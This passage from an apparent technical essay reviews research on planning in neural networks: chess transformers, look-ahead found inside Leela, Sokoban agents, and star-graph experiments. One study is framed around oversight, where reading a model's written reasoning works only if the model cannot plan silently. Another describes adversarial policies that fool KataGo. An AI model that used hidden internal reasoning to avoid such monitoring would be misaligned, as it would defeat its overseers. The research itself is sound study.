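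EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows exponentially with the input. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and here the limit is a theorem with no conjecture attached: no polynomial-time program solves them at every size. One can run a polynomial-size network in polynomial time, so no such network plays generalised chess perfectly on every board, however its layers are arranged. (Strictly, the proof requires that some reasonably fast procedure produce the network for each board size. If training could take exponentially long, or if someone could pick an unrelated network for each size, the claim would still be widely believed but nobody has proved it.)

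The same theorem applies to AlphaGo's search. A program that runs 1,600 simulations per move, or any number that grows polynomially with the board, also runs in polynomial time, so it can't play perfectly on every board. MCTS approaches perfect play only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. EXPTIME-completeness is therefore no reason to prefer a search program to a network. The two differ on easier problems, such as evaluating a circuit. A step-by-step program does this quickly, but a shallow network probably can't do it for large circuits.

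Worst cases are also a poor guide to ordinary play. Wolfe reports that Go positions involving ladders, the capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But the proof relies on specially constructed positions on huge boards, and a human beginner can follow the ladders that come up in normal games. Hex on boards of arbitrary size is also PSPACE-complete, yet Jones's networks reached perfect play on the 9×9 board.

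### When depth beats width

A developer with a fixed number of weights has to choose between making a network deeper and making it wider, because each added layer takes weights that could have gone into width. In 2020 Levine, Wies and colleagues, in *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*, tried to work out when adding depth helps more than adding width.

They used a measure called separation rank, which divides the input into two halves, A and B, and expresses the network's output as a sum of products, each a function of A alone times a function of B alone. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. A rank of 1 means the network processes the halves separately, and a high rank means that how it processes one half depends heavily on the other.

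An attention layer uses the previous layer's output three times, to compute the queries, the keys they are compared with, and the values it passes on. The number of inputs that can interact therefore roughly triples with each layer. Levine and colleagues proved that this growth continues up to a depth of about log₃ d, where d is the width, and that below this threshold no reasonable amount of widening makes up for missing layers. At a width of 1,000, the threshold is a little over six layers. To match a six-layer network of that width, a three-layer network would need a width of about 200,000, and a two-layer network about 2 × 10¹⁷.

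Past the threshold, the vector is too narrow to support more of this growth, and extra depth and extra width raise the separation rank at similar rates. Levine and colleagues conclude that self-attention mixes its inputs so effectively that it soon uses up the available width. The careful version of the claim about layers needed the same condition, that the stream must be wide enough for added layers to be useful.

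The proof is for a simplified transformer without softmax, ReLU or layer normalisation, which are standard parts of the real thing. Levine and colleagues therefore also trained complete transformers on English Wikipedia. Among small networks, 12 and 24 layers did about equally well with the same number of weights. Among larger and wider ones, the 24-layer networks were better. In a longer version of the work, *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), they went up to 48 layers and found that a network can also be too deep for its size and do worse than a shallower, wider one. They then extrapolated the best shape for much larger models:

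| Weights | Layers and width in GPT-3 family | Best layers and width by their fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 24 and 2,048 | 42 and 1,550 |
| 13 billion | 40 and 5,140 | 60 and 4,200 |
| 175 billion | 96 and 12,288 | 80 and 13,500 |
| 1 trillion | none trained | 95 and 30,100 |

From the first row to the last, the number of weights grows about 770-fold, the best width about 19-fold, and the best depth only from 42 layers to 95. On this estimate, someone with a much larger budget should spend most of it on width, and the few hundred layers in the proposal would be too many even for a model with a trillion weights.

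That conclusion applies only to predicting ordinary text, which is what Levine and colleagues measured. Most words in an encyclopedia can be predicted without a long chain of reasoning, but tracking shuffles requires one, and Merrill and Sabharwal found that extra width hardly helps there. Separation rank measures how strongly parts of the input interact, and is a poor guide to how many steps have to happen in order. A developer who chose a network's depth and width by its average performance on text could easily end up with too few layers for planning. Adding enough layers might make text prediction somewhat worse.

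### What it would cost to imitate tree search

The inefficiencies described so far apply to particular designs, but Byrnes made a more general argument in his 2020 post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* He guessed, with low confidence, that a neural network imitating MCTS might be a million times less efficient than the real program. He was considering a standard recurrent network that training had somehow pushed into carrying out the search. Such a network runs on a graphics processor, which does many simple operations in parallel. Byrnes believed the network would have to use those operations to imitate a computer that works one step at a time, and then run MCTS, itself a highly parallel algorithm, on the imitated computer. The waste comes from these two layers of imitation, which an engineer at DeepMind can avoid by writing MCTS to run directly on the hardware. The post gives no calculation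 for the figure of a million.

The writer Gwern disagreed in the comments. His main counterexample was TreeQN, a neural network that builds a tree of possible futures and plans over it within its own computation, and is trained end to end. It runs on ordinary hardware and shows no sign of a million-fold slowdown. Gwern also argued that imitating the search was unnecessary. He wrote that the policy network accounts for nearly all of the system's strength and search mostly corrects occasional blind spots, so a larger MuZero given ten to a thousand times more compute could probably match the full system with its policy alone. He cited Jones's results on Hex. Jones's exchange rate gives a factor of about 530 for AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations, which falls within Gwern's range, though a rate measured on Hex may not hold for Go. Another commenter objected, correctly, that AlphaGo Zero was much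 weaker without its search.

Byrnes gave up the general claim. He added a note to the post saying that he should have written about specific architectures, each of which will be very inefficient at some kinds of computation, and never mentioned neural-network calculations as a whole. In the discussion he accepted that the usual toolkit of neural-network code covers a much wider range of efficient algorithms than he had thought. But after looking at TreeQN's code, he pointed out that people had deliberately written the tree-handling operations into it.

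Gwern seems to have been right about efficiency. Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling design also supports him, because it maps a parallel algorithm onto attention layers without imitating a serial computer. It still uses thousands of checks where a program needs 15, so the loss of efficiency evidently depends on the algorithm and the architecture, and no single factor could describe it. Byrnes's other objection to transformers in the same post holds up better. He wrote that a person can think about a problem for longer, but a transformer's finite number of layers limits how long it can deliberate. This is true of a single forward pass, and the TC⁰ results are a more exact version of much the same point. His 2023 warning at the top of the post applies to this argument too.

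TreeQN, however, has a tree built into its architecture and hand-written code that expands it. That leaves a problem for the proposal, because an ordinary transformer starts with no such structure and training would have to produce one.

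## Game networks that choose moves without search

An ordinary transformer, with no search tree in its architecture, can play fast chess at grandmaster level even when the program around it examines only the current position. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a network and released the data as ChessBench (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024).

### Learning from Stockfish's estimates

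Ruoss and colleagues started with 10 million games between people on the website Lichess. These games contained about 530 million different positions. They ran Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on explicit search, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a move was to lead to a win.

The network takes a position and one possible move, and predicts Stockfish's evaluation of that move. To play, a short program runs the network on each legal move, typically about 30, and picks the one with the highest prediction. The program compares the legal moves but doesn't look ahead to later ones, so the network has to account for each move's consequences within a forward pass.

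Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between Stockfish, AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero (an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design) and their own networks. They also tested each player on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the player found the whole winning sequence.

| Player | How it picks a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 270 million weights | Rates each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
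| Leela, policy only | One forward pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | Rates the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network can't have solved most of them from memory. It did nearly as well on these puzzles as AlphaZero did with tree search. In the tournament, its Elo rating was 412 points below that of the Stockfish version that had supplied its labels, which implies an expected score of about 8.5% against that version.

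The "grandmaster level" in the paper refers to the network's rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. Against bots, the network was rated only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people and bots form separate rating pools, that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that people resign lost positions while bots play on. The version of Stockfish used to label the training data had a Lichess rating of 2713, but it earned that rating mostly against other bots, and the network had not surpassed it.

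Playing on helped the bots because the network had trouble finishing games. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. In an overwhelming position, the network could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by playing the move chosen by Stockfish, which uses search, whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99%.

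### What size, depth and data contributed

The smallest of the three main networks had 9 million weights and a rating of 2025. The second had the same eight layers but was four times wider, with 136 million weights and a rating of 2259. The third kept that width and doubled the layers to 16, giving it 270 million weights and a rating of 2299. Widening added 234 points and deepening only 40, although the deepening came second, when there may have been less left to gain.

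A separate experiment varied depth while keeping the networks at about 9 million weights, so deeper networks were narrower. Each network trained on a million games. The 8-layer network solved 79.5% of puzzles, the 16-layer network 81.3% and the 32-layer network 79.5%. These figures are probably noisy, since the 4-layer network solved only 40.5% while the 2-layer network solved 54.7%. Ruoss and colleagues had thought that deeper networks might unroll a longer search across their layers. Their results show little sign of this past 16 layers, but a wider 32-layer network might do better.

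More data helped at every network size. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million weights or more began to overfit, fitting their training positions at the expense of new ones. Training on 100,000 games prevented this. The variety of positions also mattered. When Ruoss and colleagues sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings were repeated many times, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

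Giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each move made surprisingly little difference to the small network's puzzle accuracy. A longer search produces better labels, but a network of that size apparently couldn't make use of the improvement.

The version closest to the proposal names a move directly in one forward pass. The small network was 492 Elo points weaker when trained to name Stockfish's best move than when trained to rate every legal move. The gap was 252 points when both versions had the same number of training examples. Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because a single best move carries less information than a full set of estimates. Leela's results support this explanation. Its policy learns how a tree search divided its visits among all the moves, and reaches 2292 Elo with a single forward pass.

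### The search is in the training data

Labelling the positions took the equivalent of 8,864 days (about 24 years) of continuous Stockfish computation. ChessBench is therefore amortisation on a large scale, like the network trained on solved mazes. The 270-million-weight network takes about 0.06 seconds per position, and Stockfish, at the labelling setting, takes about 1.5 seconds. By the earlier formula, the network must play roughly 520 million moves, about the number of positions in the training set, to recover the labelling time alone. This estimate favours the network, because Stockfish could presumably match the network's strength in much less than 1.5 seconds.

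Learning from labels also limits how strong the network can become. Ruoss and colleagues say the method needs a strong player to begin with and is unlikely to produce a much stronger one. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit by using each improved network in a new search.

Leela follows the same cycle as AlphaGo Zero, and its networks have kept improving at play without search. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the project's BT4 transformer had fewer weights than its best convolutional network, an older design, but its policy was 270 Elo points stronger. According to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), BT4 solved more puzzles with its policy alone than DeepMind's best network did by rating every move.

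*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela network with 191 million weights. The network is rated 2374 when it plays its policy's first choice and 2466 when it chooses by evaluating the position after each legal move, on a scale that fixes DeepMind's best network at 2299. The policy needs about a 56th of the arithmetic that DeepMind's network uses per move. Much of the improvement comes from fitting the network to chess. Each square is a token, and an added component uses the position to adjust which squares attend to which, so that a rook's square can attend to the squares the rook could reach. In small networks, this component added 83 points compared with a standard way of encoding the squares' locations.

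This network learned from self-play games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 nodes per move. Monroe and colleagues also found that the type of network guiding the search in the training games made almost no difference. They conclude that the strength of the player supplying the examples matters far more than its type of network.

Better networks have not made search redundant in chess. Monroe and colleagues put their network back into the full engine, where it added more than 100 points over an older network and helped Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a computer chess cup. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search in April 2026, but these come from a different rating list, so they can't be compared with 2374. Within the DeepMind tournament, searching with 400 simulations added 566 points to Leela's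 policy. AlphaGo Zero gained much more from search, 2,130 points, but it also used a much larger search.

### Signs of looking ahead inside Leela

As with the mazes, a high rating doesn't show whether the network looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. (It appears to be the Leela network in the table above, although Ruoss and colleagues describe theirs as convolutional.) Because each square is a token, researchers can examine what the network stores at a particular square after each layer.

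Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network works out this line before choosing the knight move, it should have information about the rook move somewhere, and damaging that information should make the network less likely to choose the knight move.

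To test this, they slightly altered a position, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. They ran the strong network on both positions. Then they used a technique called activation patching: they ran the network on the original position again, but replaced its numbers for one square after one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how much this lowered the log-odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave that move.

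Patching the square of the third move after layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging of the 61 squares in each puzzle other than the third move's square, the first move's square and the altered one. Patching that square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, the important square was the first move's, as one would expect if information about the third move had reached it by then.

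Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that head's weight between the two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as rooks or knights. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square, which kept the network from computing what the piece would do there, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

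Finally, they trained a probe, a very simple model that tries to read a fact from the network's internal numbers. It identified the third move with up to 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The patching and the cut attention weight show that the network uses this information, whereas a probe alone would show only that it is present.

The puzzles were unusual, however, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also traced only one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

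*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work on the same network, finding effects from the fifth move and weak signs of the seventh, which seems to be near the limit of its look-ahead. The same attention head also carried information back from these later moves, and it responded more to the pattern of squares than to how far ahead the move was. This is some evidence of a reusable step, though the effects varied widely between kinds of puzzle.

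Cruz also picked 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Corrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, so it compares at least two continuations. He says he can't rule out that this is sophisticated pattern matching. Even if it is search, it is small compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations.

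In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that BT4 processes competing moves in largely parallel pathways. This resembles the shallow, parallel search that suits a fixed number of layers.

### Right answers that the last layers override

Lin and colleagues give an example in which White can checkmate in one move. BT4 gives that move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. They attribute this to the network overrating a defensive consideration. A tree search that tried the mating move would determine from the rules that the game was over, without needing an estimate.

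Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that such errors can happen even when the look-ahead works. They took the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and read off the move it would have chosen after each layer. Played as a separate player, the choice after 12 of the 15 layers has a rating of about 1117, and the final choice 2268. (The early choices may be somewhat better than they appear, because the network's output stage was trained to read only the last layer.)

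A middle layer of the network often ranked the correct move in a puzzle first, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The network still represented the future moves, and they still affected its output, but in most cases the last layers ranked a quiet move above the winning sacrifice or check. When they adjusted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

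They suggest that cautious moves are usually right in the training games, and that the network learned to favor them even in positions where they are wrong. On the puzzles, Leela's training search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. This supports their explanation, because the network would have learned the correct moves if these positions had come up in training.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. A program that played out both moves and compared the network's evaluations would therefore have corrected nearly all of these errors. This very small explicit search would have helped even though the network had already learned to look ahead.

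### Sokoban agents that learned to plan without examples of search

All these chess networks learned from the output of search programs, so their look-ahead might depend on having examples to imitate. Agents that play Sokoban had no such examples. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible long before that becomes obvious.

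Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game by trial and error, with rewards for progress. The network had no search program, simulator or tree structure like TreeQN's. It had three recurrent layers, which ran three times before each move and kept a memory from one move to the next. The agent did better than networks with built-in planning structures. It also solved more puzzles when given a few extra steps of computation before its first move. The board doesn't change during those steps, so an agent that only recognised positions should gain nothing from them.

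*Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) found that the network gets extra time on complicated levels by walking in circles before it commits to a push.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes revealed whole routes that the agent had not yet started on. When they wrote a different route into the network's memory, the agent tended to follow it. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra steps.

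Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network's memory is a stack of grids, called channels, each laid out like the board. Some channels stand for a direction. A high number on a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. The network extends a plan by spreading these numbers to neighbouring squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two parts meet. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps so another route can grow, which would be called backtracking in an ordinary search program.

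This is the best evidence here that training can teach a network to repeat a planning step, but the architecture helped a great deal. The network ran the same layers in a loop. Those layers were convolutional, so they applied the same small calculation at every square, and a rule for extending a path in one corner of the board worked everywhere else. A transformer with separate weights in each layer has neither advantage. The boards were also small, and their layout suits a method that moves from square to neighbouring square, whereas a plan for proving a theorem has no such layout.

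### What the games made easy

Chess and Sokoban also spared these networks much of the work that a general planner would have to do. The rules never change, and in chess a program supplies the legal moves. Without that list, the ChessBench network would be lost. If it chooses from all 1,968 moves that its notation allows, its first choice is legal in at most about a tenth of positions, because training never taught it to rate illegal moves. (The version that names Stockfish's move directly nearly always picks a legal one.)

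Training labels were also unlimited in practice. Stockfish can rate the moves in any chess position using 50 milliseconds of computing per move, and Leela can keep playing itself for as long as computing power is available. In Sokoban, the game signals when a box reaches its target, so the agent could practise without a teacher. Nobody has a similar source of reliable ratings for the steps of a business plan or a research project.

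The goal was also fixed. ChessBench's labels all measure the chance of winning, and the network has no input for a different goal, such as playing for a draw or keeping the queen as long as possible. Pursuing one would require new labels and more training. A search program could keep its rules and tree and change only the scoring, although a learned policy and value would then be poor guides. The planning claim requires a network that takes its goal as input along with the problem.

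A small change to chess shows that the 9-million-weight network depends on familiar positions. Fischer random chess uses the usual board and pieces but shuffles the starting positions on the back row. The network's rating fell 515 points, from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Fischer random. The basic tactics are the same in both versions, so a network that had learned a general method of looking ahead should have lost fewer points. Ruoss and colleagues did not report the same test for their larger networks, which might lose less.

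### How strong Go programs lose to strange play

Search doesn't fully protect a program from unfamiliar positions either. KataGo is an open-source Go program of the same type as AlphaGo Zero and is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman.

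The program that beat KataGo usually won by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn this method, and a strong amateur used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the games.

Search helped, since KataGo's network alone lost even more often, but KataGo still lost most of its games to the attack when it ran ten million simulations per move. This is probably because the search relies on the network to evaluate positions and choose which moves to explore. If the network assigns a high value to every position in which the ring still stands, the average of those values is also high. If the policy gives the rescuing move a low probability, the search may hardly try it. The search would detect the capture from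 the rules if it reached that position, but the network directs it to other moves.

More training on such positions has not solved the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested versions of KataGo trained against the attack, along with a program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. Even in Go, millions of self-play games did not remove this weakness. In problems stated in words, unfamiliar cases are more common and wrong estimates are harder to detect, so a network's evaluations could not be relied on, whether it plans internally or guides a search.

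## Whether training discovers a way to plan

In theory, a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of its input's length can find a path through a graph. To test whether training produces such a network, researchers have relied heavily on one small puzzle, the star graph. A chess network might do better than guessing by recognising a familiar kind of position, but a network can't do that on the star graph.

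### A puzzle without partial clues

A star graph has a start node at the centre and several branches of equal length. This one has three branches with three nodes each, and the start is node 7:

- 7 – 2 – 9 – 4
- 7 – 5 – 1 – 8
- 7 – 3 – 6 – 0

The network gets the nine edges in random order (6–0, 7–3, 1–8, 2–9, 7–5, 9–4, 3–6, 5–1, 7–2), the start node (7), and a target at the end of one branch (here node 8), but not the drawing. It has to name the first node on the path from 7 to 8, which is 5.

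The edges near the start don't reveal the answer. Nodes 2, 5 and 3 each appear in two edges, one of them shared with 7, and all three branches are equally long. The numbers are reassigned at random for each new graph, so no number is more likely to be correct than another. The edge at the target, 8, leads only to 1, which isn't a possible answer, so the network has to continue from 1 to 5 and from 5 to the start. By the usual count, tracing this path takes three latent planning steps, which are steps of lookahead that the network performs within a forward pass without writing them down. Adding a node to every branch adds one step, so an experimenter can set the required depth exactly. A network that can't follow the chain will be right one time in three.

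### The shortcut that hides the failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) and trained networks to write out the whole path, which is 7, 5, 1, 8 in the example. They used teacher forcing, the standard method for training language models, in which the network predicts each token from the correct text before it. If the text so far is 7, 5, the network can find the edge that leads on from 5 and copy the 1, and it can then find the 8 in the same way. Only the first choice, the 5, requires planning.

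The networks learned only the lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a recurrent network called Mamba on 200,000 graphs until the networks fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks picked the right branch about as often as they would have by guessing. When given a random first node, they nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

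The cheat also makes the failure hard to notice. In the three-branch example, a network that guesses the first node and copies the other two would predict about 78% of the nodes correctly under teacher forcing. Its output would look like a sensible path too, because every edge in it exists.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in two ways. First, they had the networks write the path backwards, as 8, 1, 5, 7. Each node then needed only one lookup, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task. Second, they kept the original order but replaced the correct path in the input with blank tokens, so the networks had nothing to copy. Most networks then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve the puzzle. They got the nodes near the target right first and worked back towards the start, without being told to.

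They concluded that next-token training was at fault. They also conjectured, but did not test, that it would cause similar failures in harder tasks such as writing stories, where an author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it.

### Mixing easy and hard graphs

A year later, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer that could look ahead up to 20 steps in graphs of up to 41 nodes. The model had to name only the next node on the way to the goal, so it could not use the Clever Hans cheat.

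Success depended on which graphs the network trained on. Saparov and colleagues trained a separate network on each of three collections, using 883 million examples each time. The first collection contained random graphs, in which the goal was usually only one or two steps away. The network trained on it was right 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% of the time at five. The second collection contained every distance from 1 to 20 equally often and was designed to make simple rules of thumb useless. The network trained on it was at least 96% accurate at every distance. The third contained star graphs whose branches varied in number and length. The network trained on these solved new star graphs almost perfectly and also did well on the second collection.

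Saparov and colleagues then looked at how the successful networks worked. At each node's position, the network stores the set of nodes it has identified as reachable from that node. Each layer merges sets that overlap, so the networks had learned a version of the doubling method that Merrill and Sabharwal proved possible. Saparov and colleagues could trace this method in at least 92% of the examples they analysed from the network trained on all distances, compared with 5% or fewer for an untrained network.

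The learned version is less efficient than the one in the proof. Only about 70 to 85% of the merges joined the largest sets available, so the sets often grew by less than they could have. The network had more layers than it needed for 20 steps, so training did not require efficient merging. Saparov and colleagues think this explains why a network they trained only on distances up to 12 became less accurate at longer ones. Its accuracy was 99% at 13 steps and 96% at 14, but it fell to 84% at 15 and to about half from 17 onwards. The network had learned a repeated step, as the data claim requires, but repeating it did not work reliably far beyond the training distances.

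Training succeeded less often as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues ran the same training from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and almost none of the runs succeeded as the size approached 50 nodes. They also tried larger networks on graphs of 31 nodes, going from 0.9 million to 60.4 million weights. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner but did not need noticeably fewer examples to solve the task. These networks were wider, not deeper, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding layers. Even the largest was tiny compared with language models, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger networks might behave differently.

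Their main networks also differed from language models in letting each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. A version without this advantage had the same trouble with scale. So did networks trained on graphs written as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", rather than as lists of numbered edges. In graphs written this way, finding a path amounts to finding a proof.

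### How many steps a network finds without easier examples

Saparov and colleagues' training data contained problems of every difficulty, so a network could learn to look one step ahead and then build on that. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the easier problems by training each network on star graphs of a single branch length, and they required only the first node as the answer. They were interested in safety, because people can supervise a model by reading its written reasoning only if the model can't do the same reasoning without writing it out.

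They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. Guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. A network counted as able to plan m steps if, for at least one value of k, it did so well that guessing would match it less than once in 100,000 tries. They started at three steps, because with two the answer is simply the target's neighbour.

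| Model | Preparation | Most steps above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
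| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

(Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Qwen is a family of openly released language models, and the number after the hyphen gives its weights in billions.)

The small transformer perfectly solved three-step graphs with up to five branches. Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported complete failure, but Xu and colleagues note that the earlier work had not examined branches this short. On four-step graphs, the small transformer never did better than guessing. Its attention patterns on the larger graphs it solved suggest that it worked backwards, with early layers attending to the target and later layers to nodes closer to the start.

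Xu and colleagues repeated the training with 16 and then 32 layers, and skill at four steps stayed at zero or below. More attention heads and a wider vector didn't help either, and sometimes made the network worse at three steps. This is a problem for the layers claim, because eight layers are already enough for a four-step chain at one lookup per layer, but the network did not learn to use them that way in training.

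Xu and colleagues also showed that the same small network could make longer plans. They trained it to write out the path backwards from the target, then removed the written steps one at a time so that it had to do more of the work internally. It could then plan six steps on graphs with two branches while writing only the answer. So weights that can plan six steps exist for this network, even though it could not discover a four-step plan by itself. On graphs with three or more branches, the method failed on plans of four or more steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but a failure of training would produce much the same results.

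Pretraining on huge amounts of text helped more with wide graphs than with deep ones. The small transformer couldn't handle ten branches, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved three-step graphs with ten branches perfectly but couldn't go beyond three steps. The larger models reached four or five steps. The results at five steps are erratic. Qwen 3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o solved all but the four-branch graphs. Four branches should not be harder than five, so chance probably affects whether a model learns the method in training, and repeated runs might move some of these limits by a step.

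Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they tested it by prompting alone, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Its limit of five steps without examples is partly due to their strict threshold. At six steps it scored above guessing for every number of branches, with an average skill of 0.19, but no single result met the threshold. With three solved examples in the prompt, it managed seven steps and failed at eight.

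They read the results as evidence that scale alone does little for planning depth. A fine-tuned GPT-4o did indeed manage only two more steps than the 1.6-million-weight transformer. But when the prompt included solved examples, GPT-4o was near guessing at five steps, so its limit on that test was four, while GPT-5.4 reached seven. That is a considerable improvement between two models from the same company, though still far short of the 20 steps that Saparov and colleagues got from a six-layer model with the right training data.

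Fine-tuned models could also handle longer plans than they were trained on. Xu and colleagues took models trained only on five-step graphs and tested them on longer ones. According to the abstract, the learned method works up to eight steps. In the detailed results, Qwen 3-32B did better than guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, and GPT-4o on graphs of up to nine. Either figure is surprising, because models trained directly on six-step graphs learned nothing, so carrying out a longer plan was evidently easier than discovering one.

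When these models failed on longer graphs, many of their wrong answers were on the correct branch, like answering 1 instead of 5 in the example. For Qwen 2.5-7B, which had trained on three steps, 95% of errors were of this kind. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to take a fixed number of steps back from the target instead of continuing until it reached the start. Planning over problems of unknown length requires continuing until the start.

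The puzzle itself isn't difficult. When Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen models to write the path backwards before answering, the models solved graphs with 20 steps almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. Writing each node takes one lookup, and training corrects each node separately.

### Why the whole chain has to appear at once

Suppose a network training on five-step graphs has learned to follow the chain from the target for three steps but no further. It still can't identify the correct branch, so its error is no lower than that of a network that has learned nothing. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the three correct steps or favor adding a fourth.

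Bachmann and Nagarajan quantify this. If each of l steps could be any of c operations, and the answer improves only when all of them are right, the learner has to find one combination among cˡ. With ten operations and five steps, there are 100,000 combinations. If the learner could learn the steps one at a time, it would have to try at most 50 operations. Real training doesn't try combinations one by one, and their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but Xu and colleagues' training curves look much as this argument would lead one to expect. Accuracy first rises to the level of guessing, as the network learns to name some neighbour of the start, and then stays flat. In successful runs it later jumps almost straight to 100%, while in the others the network memorises its training graphs.

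Easier examples let the network learn the chain of lookups one step at a time. On a graph whose branches have only two nodes, a single lookup from the target gives the answer, so training rewards that lookup. Branches with three nodes then require only one more lookup. This progression is called a curriculum. It works even when the easy and hard examples arrive in random order, because the network can learn from the hard ones only after it has mastered the easy ones.

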